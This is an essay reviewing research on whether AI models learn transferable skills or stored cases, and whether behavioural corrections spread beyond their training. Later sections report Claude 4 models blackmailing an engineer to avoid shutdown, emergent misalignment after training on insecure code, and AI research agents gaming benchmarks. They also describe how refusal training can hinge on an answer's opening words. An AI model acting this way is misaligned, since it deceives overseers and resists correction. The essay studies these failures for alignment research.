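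Developers then create practice material. For arithmetic, a program can generate problems with known answers. For office work, developers build an *RL environment*, a simulated task with an automatic check. In a bookkeeping environment, the model might have to calculate the quarter's total from a spreadsheet with a duplicated invoice, and the check would compare its figure with the correct one.

Training models on known weaknesses is now an industry. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes a supply chain of companies whose environments teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an industry analysis, attributes 18 months of OpenAI's progress to post-training and RL, because the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o.

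### Telling a skill from stored cases

Suppose the training data includes this problem: "Anna has 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 5. How many pencils are left?" The answer is 31. A tester can change the problem in several ways, but a model can pass each of these tests without having the skill.

| Test | Example | How a model could pass without the skill |
|---|---|---|
| New numbers or wording | 4 boxes of 15, and she gives away 7 | It has stored the template |
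| Fresh problem | A question from a contest held after training | The question closely resembles an old one |
| Another domain | The same steps, applied to computer memory | It also trained on that domain |
| The taught method is wrong | She gives away 40 pencils | It has stored this type of trick question |

The last test is the most demanding because the familiar method still produces a number, here −4. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes a related failure, in which models copy steps from a worked example in the prompt into a new problem that shares only its wording. *MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of mathematics, on the view that real generalisation means adapting to new rules as well as solving harder problems.

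Results often contain evidence of both skill and memory. *Reveree* (2026) tested agents that analyse compiled software to solve security puzzles. In one collection, renaming and rewording the puzzles changed no model's solve rate by more than 5 points, but models could recall some answers from the descriptions alone. *AssayBench* (2026) asked models to predict the results of biology experiments. Gemini 3 Pro did better on experiments that other researchers had cited often, which suggests memory. But leading models still outperformed the others on the newest experiments, which memory can't easily explain.

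### The same problems with new numbers

The best-known test of this type is GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh and others, 2024), which took 100 grade-school math problems from a public test and created 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. It reported that scores fell consistently across 25 models and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-tested 20 of those models. They estimated the effect of the new versions with

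$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + bV + c\gamma + u_q$$

where $p$ is the probability of a right answer, $V$ is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, and $u_q$ allows for some questions being harder than others. The term $\gamma$ adds up the logarithms of the whole numbers in the question, so making one number ten times larger raises it by 1. They needed it because the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what the 2024 paper had said.

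Without the $\gamma$ term, only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. In 4 of those 8, the change was no longer significant after accounting for larger numbers. Długosz and colleagues could explain the drop solely by patterns learned from the training data in only 2 models.

This weakens the 2024 conclusion but doesn't refute it. With only 100 original questions, a real drop of two or three points can easily fail to reach statistical significance. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) had the same limitation when it tested three other open models, whose accuracy fell by 4.6, 0.7 and 1.8 points on similar variants. All 20 models in the re-test also have fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none is recent.

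*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested four somewhat newer models on the same 100 problems, with more kinds of alterations. The scores below for altered problems give more weight to larger changes.

| Change to the problem | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
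| Rewording | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |

In 2024, one irrelevant clause could lower a model's accuracy by up to 65%. Here only GPT-4o mini had serious trouble with irrelevant sentences.

The models were much worse at noticing impossible premises. The three commercial models caught them only 7–8% of the time and otherwise mostly calculated an answer. Golsefid's instruction to give a final number may have encouraged this, but under the same instructions all four models flagged at least 92% of the questions with missing information. They seem to check whether they have enough numbers to calculate with, and much less often whether the story makes sense. Phi-4-mini was the weakest model at ordinary problems but caught 47% of the impossible ones, so this ability doesn't simply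 rise with general skill.

Stronger models from 2025 also lost little accuracy when problems were reworded. In *MathRobust-LV* (2025), GPT-5 lost less than one point and two Claude models lost 3.3 points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved slightly. *RIDE* (2025) altered contest problems to make them harder as well as different. On AIME 2024, GPT-5's score fell from 93.3% to 86.7%, or about two problems, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 53.3% to 36.7%, or about five. *RIDE* also used GPT-5 to remove faulty problems, which may have favoured that model.

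Targeted training can improve performance on altered problems. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026) trained models on the logical relations in a problem. On GSM-Symbolic, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 52.9% before training, 70.7% after ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions and 79.6% after the targeted training. Two Qwen models showed similar advantages. The targeted training therefore taught more than the answers to its own examples. However, all the models still did worse on the variants than on the original test, and both tests cover only grade-school mathematics.

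### Shortcuts that models know but seldom use

A skill also includes knowing when to use it. A person asked for 98 × 14 may work out 100 × 14 − 2 × 14 instead of multiplying digit by digit. *SenseMath* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use such shortcuts. Its 4,800 multiple-choice problems come in matched versions with a clean shortcut, a partial one, or none (the *controls*).

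The tests covered five small or older models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1 mini. When simply asked to reason step by step, the models used a shortcut in only 20–39% of answers to four-digit problems that had one. When the prompt asked for easy calculations and number sense, the rate rose to 68–86%. The models could use the shortcuts but often didn't unless prompted. Even without the special prompt, they used shortcuts more often as the numbers got longer, reaching 37–59% of answers at 16 digits.

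The number-sense prompt raised GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy by 9 points both on problems with a clean shortcut and on controls. Zhuang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model reasoned better in general. But the prompt may have helped simply by making answers shorter, because they limited answers to 512 tokens and long multiplication written out in full can exceed that. Qwen3-8B gained nothing on the shortcut problems and lost 8 to 10 points on the others, where it tried shortcuts anyway.

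They also asked the models directly whether each problem had a faster solution. GPT-4o mini answered yes for every problem, including the controls. GPT-4.1 mini was right about 89% of the shortcut problems and 16% of the controls. Yet GPT-4.1 mini was 91% accurate at telling whether a finished solution used a shortcut.

However, the controls are less clean than they should be. One is 33 × 87, with the options 3031, 2973, 3187 and 2871 and a note that no option can be eliminated. But the answer must end in 1, because 3 × 7 = 21, and must be below 33 × 90 = 2970, which leaves only 2871. Another control is 47 × 40, which most people would do in their heads. A model that answers yes to these isn't obviously wrong. Qwen3-8B's overuse of shortcuts is better evidence of poor judgment, because its accuracy fell when it overused them.

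Zhuang and colleagues trained models on 500 mathematics problems to prefer shortcut solutions over long ones, which helped a little. On 171 other problems that suit shortcuts, Qwen3-8B rose from 65% to 68%, a gain of about five problems that could be chance. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 21.5% to 37.5% after a version of the training that included imitating the solutions. Qwen's scores on seven other tests changed by no more than 4 points. These results don't show whether the models learned to recognize when a shortcut fails, which was the weakness the experiments had exposed.

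### Does the method change when the problem does?

When a model gets an altered problem wrong, it may have repeated its old method, or it may have chosen a new one and applied it incorrectly. In *SHAPE of Thinking*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by labelling the heuristics in each written solution. Their eleven categories come from research on mathematics teaching and include splitting a problem into cases, working backward and checking the result. Another language model assigned the labels and scored 77% against labels that people had agreed on, using a measure that penalizes both missed and mistaken labels.

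They used 115 hard mathematics problems from the MATH-Perturb set, each altered in two ways. A *simple* alteration keeps the method of solution, as when $x^2-5x+6=0$ becomes $x^2-7x+12=0$, which a student can also solve by factoring. A *hard* alteration looks just as minor but requires a different method, as when the same equation becomes $x^2-5x+5=0$, which cannot be factored using whole numbers.

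To compare two solutions, they took the share of each heuristic $h$ in one, $P_h$, and in the other, $Q_h$, and calculated

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_h P_h\log_2\frac{P_h}{M_h} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_h Q_h\log_2\frac{Q_h}{M_h}, \qquad M_h = \frac{P_h+Q_h}{2}$$

$D$ is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they share no heuristics. If one solution splits its steps equally between two heuristics, $D$ is about 0.04 when the other solution's split is 74 to 26 and about 0.07 when it is 79 to 21.

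| Model | Accuracy: original | Simple | Hard | Shift in heuristics: simple | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 96.0% | 94.0% | 84.0% | 0.043 | 0.066 |
| Qwen3-32B | 92.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% | 0.047 | 0.070 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 92.0% | 95.0% | 71.0% | 0.049 | 0.072 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 97.0% | 94.0% | 76.0% | 0.041 | 0.065 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with RL | 61.7% | 58.3% | 31.3% | 0.152 | 0.253 |
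| Qwen2.5-14B with RL | 67.0% | 69.6% | 40.9% | 0.197 | 0.231 |

All six models did worst on the hard alterations, but they also changed their mix of heuristics more on them. The difference already appeared in the first five steps, so it didn't come only from models struggling at the end of a failed solution. This is evidence against the idea that models mechanically repeat the old solution.

It is weaker evidence that models recognise what the new problem needs. A harder problem may prompt more checking and more trial and error whether or not the model understands why it is harder. The categories are also broad, so a model can switch from one wrong method to another, or keep using the wrong theorem while the labels change. Song and colleagues accept that models may still reuse particular heuristics where they don't apply.

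They then compared successful solutions from four models before and after RL, and found that most solutions after RL used mixes of heuristics that the base model already used. In the Olmo pair, RL also narrowed the range, and about 29% of the base model's typical mixes had no match after RL. RL seems mainly to make some existing approaches more common, although a new approach would be hard to detect with a fixed list of eleven categories.

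Finally, they built the heuristics into training. Two versions of GRPO used the same problems and rewards. One prompted the model to plan before solving. The other also listed the eleven heuristics and asked the model to choose one, and explain why it applied, before each major step. The test prompt mentioned neither plans nor heuristics. These are average scores over five test sets:

| Model | Before RL | RL with planning | RL with planning and heuristics |
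|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Llama-8B | 46.9% | 42.8% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 30.0% | 33.6% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | 63.3% | 64.8% | 66.2% |

The largest advantage over planning alone was 7 points, for the Llama model, but planning alone had made that model worse, and its gain over the untrained model was 2.9 points. On the hard alterations, the three models scored 1.1 to 2.4 points higher than before training. The improvement is small but fairly consistent, and it remained after the prompt used to teach it was removed. Asking for a reason why a heuristic applies may be the useful part, since the models in SenseMath were bad at judging when a shortcut applies. Testing that would require a third version that lists the heuristics without asking for reasons.

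### What worked examples teach

Many fixes consist of demonstrations, the worked solutions used in SFT. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) damaged demonstrations to test whether their correctness matters most, in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*.

Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long solutions written by a reasoning model, with frequent checks, revisions and changes of approach. They then repeated the training with altered solutions. Some alterations damaged the content, for example by replacing digits at random. Others damaged the structure by shuffling the steps, deleting them, or replacing them with steps from other solutions.

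| Training data | Average on four mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.2% |
| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All reasoning steps deleted, final write-up kept | 49.5% |
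| All steps replaced with steps from other solutions | 44.5% |

The starting figure is the average of the four scores Li and colleagues report, although their table prints 56.7%. They emphasise that training on solutions with wrong answers lowered the average by only 3.2 points compared with training on correct ones. But training on correct solutions raised it by only about 12 points, so the wrong answers removed roughly a quarter of the gain. Shuffling the steps removed more than four fifths. The model trained on shuffled steps still wrote long answers and often used words like "wait", and over 92% of its answers began by reconsidering something it hadn't yet written.

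Later work supports the main finding. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) compared training on about 22,000 correct solutions with training on about 26,000 incorrect ones. The incorrect solutions produced most of the improvement in mathematics that the correct ones did, and results were similar in science and coding. *Shape of Thought* (2025) suggests this happens because a solution with a wrong final answer can still contain many correct steps. *Hint Tuning* (2026) adds that keeping only correct solutions removes many of the long attempts at difficult problems, but its comparison is uneven because the unfiltered set had 1,000 solutions and the filtered set had 421.

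These results suggest that the model learned the skill of trying something, checking it and going back if necessary. If it had only stored answers, it would have learned very little from wrong ones. It probably already had the mathematical knowledge, which would explain why a few thousand examples were enough.

An expert who creates demonstrations by hand may produce better training data by solving a problem aloud, mistakes included, than by writing a polished solution that leaves out the dead ends. When Li and colleagues trained the same model on short conventional solutions, its MATH-500 score fell from 84.8% to 70.4% and its AIME 2024 score from 16.7% to 13.3%. I would not include mistakes in demonstrations meant to teach a fact the model lacks, such as a tax rule, because a wrong example teaches the wrong rule.

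The correctness of training solutions also matters more as problems move away from the training data. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models only on valid solutions to generated grade-school problems, which substantially improved accuracy on problems longer than any in training. On problems with 15 operations, nearly every right answer came with a valid derivation, but at 23 operations, 31.6% of the right answers came with an invalid one. A right answer is therefore weaker evidence of the skill when the problem is unfamiliar.

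### Building in skills one at a time

Patel's essay of December 2025 treated all this targeted training as a sign of weakness, because people don't rehearse every piece of software they might use before starting a job. Patel argued that building in each skill beforehand is pointless if models will soon learn at work as people do, and that if they won't, AI that can do most human jobs is not close. Patel thought the laboratories' spending suggested that they expected models to remain poor at learning on the job.

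One of Patel's examples is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel argues that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and the next small task is different again, so a separate training run for each would not be worth the cost. A week earlier, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that models generalise "dramatically worse than people".

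Patel answers two objections. The first is that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel agrees about common tools such as browsers, but says that most jobs depend on company-specific knowledge. The second is that narrow training only has to produce an automated AI researcher, which can then work out how to make models learn properly. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve that problem.

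The argument has a gap, because laboratories may teach models to use Excel simply because customers will pay for it this year, whatever they believe about the next five. Narrow training may also produce broader skills. Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, wrote that models trained on checkable tasks in many environments spontaneously develop problem-solving strategies (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Deciphering Trajectory-Aided LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a possible reason. It treats each training question as a separate small task and the written reasoning as a temporary adjustment of the model to that task. Training on varied questions would then teach the model how to adjust, which should help with questions it has never seen. The paper proves that, in a simplified network, reading one more token of reasoning has the same effect as some change to the weights.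 This justifies the comparison but doesn't establish how much training on varied questions helps with new ones.

### Problems that nobody had solved

In 2026 AI systems began to solve famous open problems in mathematics. *The Mathematician's Guide to AI* (Li and Litt, 2026) discusses an early case, in which an AI system autonomously settled the Erdős unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September OpenAI announced that an internal model had shown that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid, as *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (Guillen, 2026) recounts. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, five months after Patel asked Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, whether people would understand one. Later that month Anthropic released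 a proof of a result that, according to *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026), computer scientists had long regarded as a warm-up for the P versus NP problem.

No training set contained solutions to these open problems, because nobody had solved them. Open problems are therefore the cleanest version of the fresh-problem test, and these solutions rule out the view that training on checkable problems produces only retrofits. Proofs also avoid the problem of right answers reached by invalid reasoning, because checking a proof means checking its reasoning. Aaronson (2026) complains in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that sceptics used to say they would take AI seriously once it produced such results, and now name a different milestone.

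Patel revised the forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 13, 2026), partly because of progress in fields with checkable answers. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The new forecast relies on AI first automating AI research and the rest following, a route that Patel had found very implausible eleven months earlier. One can therefore accept the forecast and still think that current models learn poorly on the job.

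It is harder to tell from the proofs which part of the training deserves credit, because better pretraining, more RL and more computing time per problem could all have contributed. A list of successes also leaves out the problems that the same systems tried and failed to solve, a selection bias that Patel and the mathematician Terence Tao have discussed. Litt also argues that current models are still weak at building theories and finding the right questions. In *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) objects to an "excessive emphasis" on automated problem solving and wants AI to support mathematical understanding as well.

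An open problem in mathematics is a new problem of a familiar kind. Developers can generate practice problems most easily and check the results most reliably in mathematics. Solving open problems is good evidence that a model can go beyond its training cases within a field that has such checks. It is much weaker evidence about legal strategy, management or medical judgment, where the right answer may take years to emerge or may never be clear. Developers training models for those fields often have to reward answers that people approve of instead, which risks the sycophancy seen in GPT-4o.

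Some skills could still carry over. Splitting a problem into cases and checking each one is useful in a contract dispute as well as in a proof. Researchers could test for this by training one of two copies of a model on mathematics and code, then giving both copies slides from a biology laboratory that neither has seen, along with a few corrections from the biologist. If the copy with this training learned faster from the corrections, training on checkable problems would have taught it something about learning on the job.

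## Does a correction to behaviour spread or stay where it was trained?

Unlike a proof, a chatbot's honesty can't be checked by a program. Developers usually correct this kind of behaviour by training the model on answers they prefer in the situations where it went wrong. They hope the correction will also spread to situations they didn't anticipate.

Suppose a shop's AI support agent tells a customer that a refund is on its way when it isn't. The developer trains the agent on a thousand refund conversations in which it tells the truth. Afterwards the agent may be honest about refunds but still invent delivery dates. It may be more honest about everything. Or it may have learned something unintended, such as sharing the shop's private fraud notes with customers in order to be candid.

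A tester can't tell these outcomes apart using only new refund conversations, because the agent does better on those conversations in all three cases. The tester also needs other situations where lying is tempting, and situations where the agent's behaviour was fine and should stay the same.

| Outcome | New refund conversations | Other chances to lie | Behaviour that was already fine |
|---|---|---|---|
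| Too narrow | Better | No change | No change |
| Spreads as intended | Better | Better | No change |
| Spreads in an unwanted direction | Better | Better or worse | Worse |

The right comparison is with a copy of the agent that had the same amount of training but without the refund conversations, because any further training changes a model somewhat.

### Refusals that miss a rewording

The best-known examples of corrections that stayed too narrow come from refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests. Research from 2024 showed that some models would refuse a request but then answer it after a simple rewording, and that a refusal could depend largely on the first few words of the answer.

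The second weakness is that training can achieve most of its effect by changing how a response opens. A refusal nearly always opens with something like "I can't help with that", and the rest is easy to predict from those words. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 99% of the time, but completes the harmful answer 90% of the time when it has opened by agreeing. In ordinary use, it gives the harmful answer 0.9% of the time. If a user finds a way to make it open by agreeing, the rate rises to 90%.

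Models have become harder to trick since then. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes tests by the AI Security Institute, a government body that examines new models. The time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. They could still bypass every system they tried. Part of the improvement comes from separate filters that companies put around their models, rather than from better refusal training.

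A similar gap appeared between chat and tool use. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that in fictional dilemmas where they could use tools such as email, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of their training against harmful behaviour had consisted of conversations without tools. Anthropic then varied the system prompts in the same training tasks and added descriptions of tools, even though the tools were of no use for the tasks. These changes substantially reduced the misbehaviour, so part of what the models had learned earlier apparently applied only in chat.

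### When bad behaviour spreads

The best evidence that the effects of narrow training can spread comes from teaching models to misbehave. Betley and others (2025) fine-tuned models to write code with security holes without telling the user about them. The models then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, such as ones about power, harm or society. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

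In a control experiment from that work, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a computer security class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned, so the code itself can't be the whole cause. What the code implied about the intentions of whoever wrote it also seems to matter.

The effect also occurs with training data other than code and in models from several companies. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews later work in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports had the same effect on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers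 from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

A very small change to the network is enough. One of the experiments in the review used a single *rank-1 adapter*, which changes a weight matrix $W$ by adding the product of two lists of numbers, $u$ and $v$. For an input with key $k$, the output becomes

$$(W + uv^\top)k = Wk + u\,(v\cdot k)$$

A matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million weights, but this change has only 8,000 adjustable numbers. The change shifts every output along the same direction $u$, by an amount that depends on how much the key overlaps with $v$. If questions about finance and society have overlapping keys at that layer, the change shifts the outputs for both. Overlapping keys also caused the interference between edited facts.

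Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that narrow fine-tuning shifted models' internal states in fairly similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. The models gave much worse answers to some test questions than to others, and their internal states before the fine-tuning partly predicted which ones.

The leading explanation is that narrow training changes which character, or *persona*, a model favours. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) summarises it from earlier work at OpenAI and elsewhere. In pretraining, a model learns to write as many kinds of people. Narrow training on bad behaviour makes it favour a harmful character, which then determines how it behaves everywhere.

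A calculation with invented numbers shows why a few examples could have such a large effect, and why the security class made a difference. Suppose that before fine-tuning the odds of a malicious character over a careful one are 1 to 10,000. The careful character puts a security hole in its code 5% of the time and the malicious one 50% of the time, so each insecure example multiplies the odds by 10. After four examples the odds are even, and after six they are 100 to 1 in favour of the malicious character. If the user asked for insecure code, both characters would write it, so the odds wouldn't change. This calculation predicts the result of the control, although training a network isn't literally the same process.

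The explanation leaves open why the model did not learn a character who is careless about code but decent about everything else, which would fit the training data just as well as a malicious one. That character must be less natural for the model, or harder to reach by training. Zhang and colleagues tried different learning schedules to see whether any led to a narrower solution, and found no strong runs that fitted the training data equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. Soligo and others (2026), cited in the review, investigated a more direct remedy, which penalises the model for drifting from its original answers during fine-tuning.

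The financial-advice experiment also suggests that the damage goes beyond dishonesty. The researchers added the internal direction that corresponds to honesty in the undamaged model to the damaged model's states. Honesty rose to between 74.6% and 79.4%, depending on the method, which is well above where it started. But the rate of misaligned answers only fell from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%, so a developer who repaired and tested only honesty would have missed the remaining misalignment.

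A company can accidentally train a commercial model to give bad advice. Careless demonstrations can do this, and so can a task whose checker the model can fool, because training that rewards cheating can also cause broad misbehaviour. OpenAI's goblins and its sycophantic GPT-4o were milder cases in which rewards had broader effects than anyone intended.

### When good behaviour spreads

If a few thousand bad examples can bring out a bad character, good examples might bring out a good one. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with reinforcement learning on fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about irreversible harm and openness to correction. A language model wrote realistic conversations that put each trait under pressure in twelve fields, from health to law, along with criteria for a good response. In one conversation, an engineer wants to update risky firmware,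 and a good answer suggests doing it in stages.

The trait model was trained on 95% ordinary RL data and 5% trait data. The baseline started from the same point and used the same amount of compute, all of it on ordinary data. On new conversations of the kind in the trait data, the trait model scored 0.607 and the baseline scored 0.406. The trait model also did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, which covered deception, cheating, safety and health advice. Its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 points. It was significantly better than the baseline on 30 and significantly worse on 3.

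They then narrowed the training data. In one run all the trait conversations were about health, and the tests were not.

| Non-health test (higher is better) | Baseline | Health-only trait training |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

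The last difference could easily be chance. Overall, the health-only model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, 14 of them significantly, and did significantly worse on one. A model whose trait data left out health and science also improved on health tests. This is good evidence that the correction spread across subjects, since a model that had learned only to be careful with patients would not be expected to cheat less on code.

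It is less clear that the *traits* caused the effect. The baseline replaced the trait conversations with ordinary RL data, so the two models differ both in what was rewarded and in how many realistic conversations they saw. Training a third model on the same conversations, with an ordinary reward for helpfulness, would separate these two factors. The error bars also reflect variation between test samples, not between training runs, and small differences between single runs have misled people before.

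Outside researchers built several of the evaluations, including the deception tests DeceptionBench and MASK, and AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. Many of the others are OpenAI's own. HealthBench, where the gains were substantial, uses criteria that physicians wrote, but Arora, an author of this paper, led the work on it. Outsiders can't repeat the full count of 44 out of 53 because OpenAI owns many of the tests, though that doesn't make those tests wrong.

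Those 53 results also shouldn't be counted as separate confirmations. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared how different alignment evaluations rank OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, and found an average correlation of only 0.107 between two evaluations. That is more than chance would produce, so the evaluations share something, but it is far too weak to treat alignment as one quantity that goes up or down. Their own trait evaluation correlated somewhat better with the others, at 0.25 on average, and very well with a few, such as DeceptionBench at 0.84.

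They also tried to undo the training. Prompts asking the models to play a harmful character did less damage to the trait model than to the baseline, while prompts asking for helpful health answers worked equally well on both. So the trait model had not simply become worse at following instructions.

In the other attempt, they fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. The trait model resisted a little better on health questions and far better on everything else. If that result holds, trait training mainly stops a bad habit from spreading to other subjects and does less to stop the model from learning it. But the comparison model had been through no RL at all, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary RL might account for some of the resistance. They call the result preliminary. They also say their fifteen traits are a starting point for research and don't settle which values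 an AI should have.

### Fixes that AI agents found

Researchers can also search for a correction that spreads. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave this search to AI agents. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on one fault at a time in a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one processor and saw the scores before trying again.

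The agents optimised three to five benchmarks for each fault. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that goes from 40% to 70% on a benchmark has closed half of the gap to 100%. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which is low when a method works poorly on any one of them. Shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.40, and a method that fails to improve one of the benchmarks scores zero. The evaluator also rejected any method that significantly lowered scores on general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions.

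| Fault | Model | Gap closed on the optimised benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violations | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
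| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

The agents were trying to raise these scores, and each is the best of about 150 attempts (44 for reward hacking), so they are somewhat too high. Better evidence comes from ten benchmarks, one for each fault, that no agent saw. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten. The chosen methods also did better on almost every comparison in Petri, an audit in which an AI tester tries to provoke the fault over several turns of conversation. They still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

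When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the fix did not generalise. For jailbreaks, the full set required them to defend against a string of odd characters that confuses the model, a role-play and a rewording of the request. A developer who trains against only the reported complaint runs the same risk as the agents did with one benchmark.

The researchers caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a lucky score, but in ten it deliberately fitted its training data to a benchmark by copying the benchmark's format. None of those ten attempts reached the top three.

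All ten faults already had good public tests, which the paper's revised title reflects. Its original title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the fixes last through long RL on other tasks, which every commercial model undergoes. Each fix in the main experiment also targeted only one fault, and they warn that fixing one can worsen another.

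In one experiment closer to practice, Claude Sonnet 5 had to fix all ten faults together in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it found a set of only about 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, while the released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. But the agent had been optimising against that same audit, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well its fix would work elsewhere.

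### Teaching the reasons

Kutasov and colleagues tested what a training example should contain for a correction to spread beyond the situations it was trained on. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three kinds of scenario designed to tempt it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it did not misbehave.

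| Further training | Amount (tokens) | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar traps, right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar traps, right action with reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on thousands of correct actions, in situations much like the test, reduced the problem by only a third. To get answers that included reasons, the researchers added instructions to the system prompt while the model wrote them, then deleted the instructions before training. These answers tended to discuss the ethics of the situation instead of just ignoring the opportunity to misbehave. Results were similar when every dataset had the same number of transcripts.

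The last row is more surprising. It covers training on conversations in which a *user* faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, without tools or any temptation of its own. This worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that resembled the test. It also gave the best overall result on a broader automated audit for misbehaviour, where training on the traps had helped much less. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model, on traps of this kind. Its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from the training data.

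A plausible reason for this is that a demonstration usually fits more than one rule. A model that declines to blackmail an engineer may have learned not to blackmail engineers, not to harm people for its own ends, or to ignore compromising emails. Anthropic gives this ambiguity as the reason for a related method called model spec midtraining. Before the demonstrations, the model trains on documents that discuss the company's rules and the reasons for them, which is meant to help it learn the intended rules from the demonstrations.

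The results don't quite prove that giving reasons caused the improvement, though. In the last step of building the advice dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's *constitution*, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. The unrevised answers were also thoughtful advice about ethical dilemmas, and presumably gave reasons too. Perhaps the reasons have to be good ones, or perhaps the rewriting improved something else. Training on answers of equal quality with the explanations removed would help test this.

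Kutasov and colleagues also trained on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, none of which looked like the tests. The blackmail rate in this experiment fell from 65% to 19%, and they report that such gains lasted through later RL. They think training works best when it both teaches principles and demonstrates good behaviour. They still consider narrow fixes sensible for a narrow problem, such as a single jailbreak.

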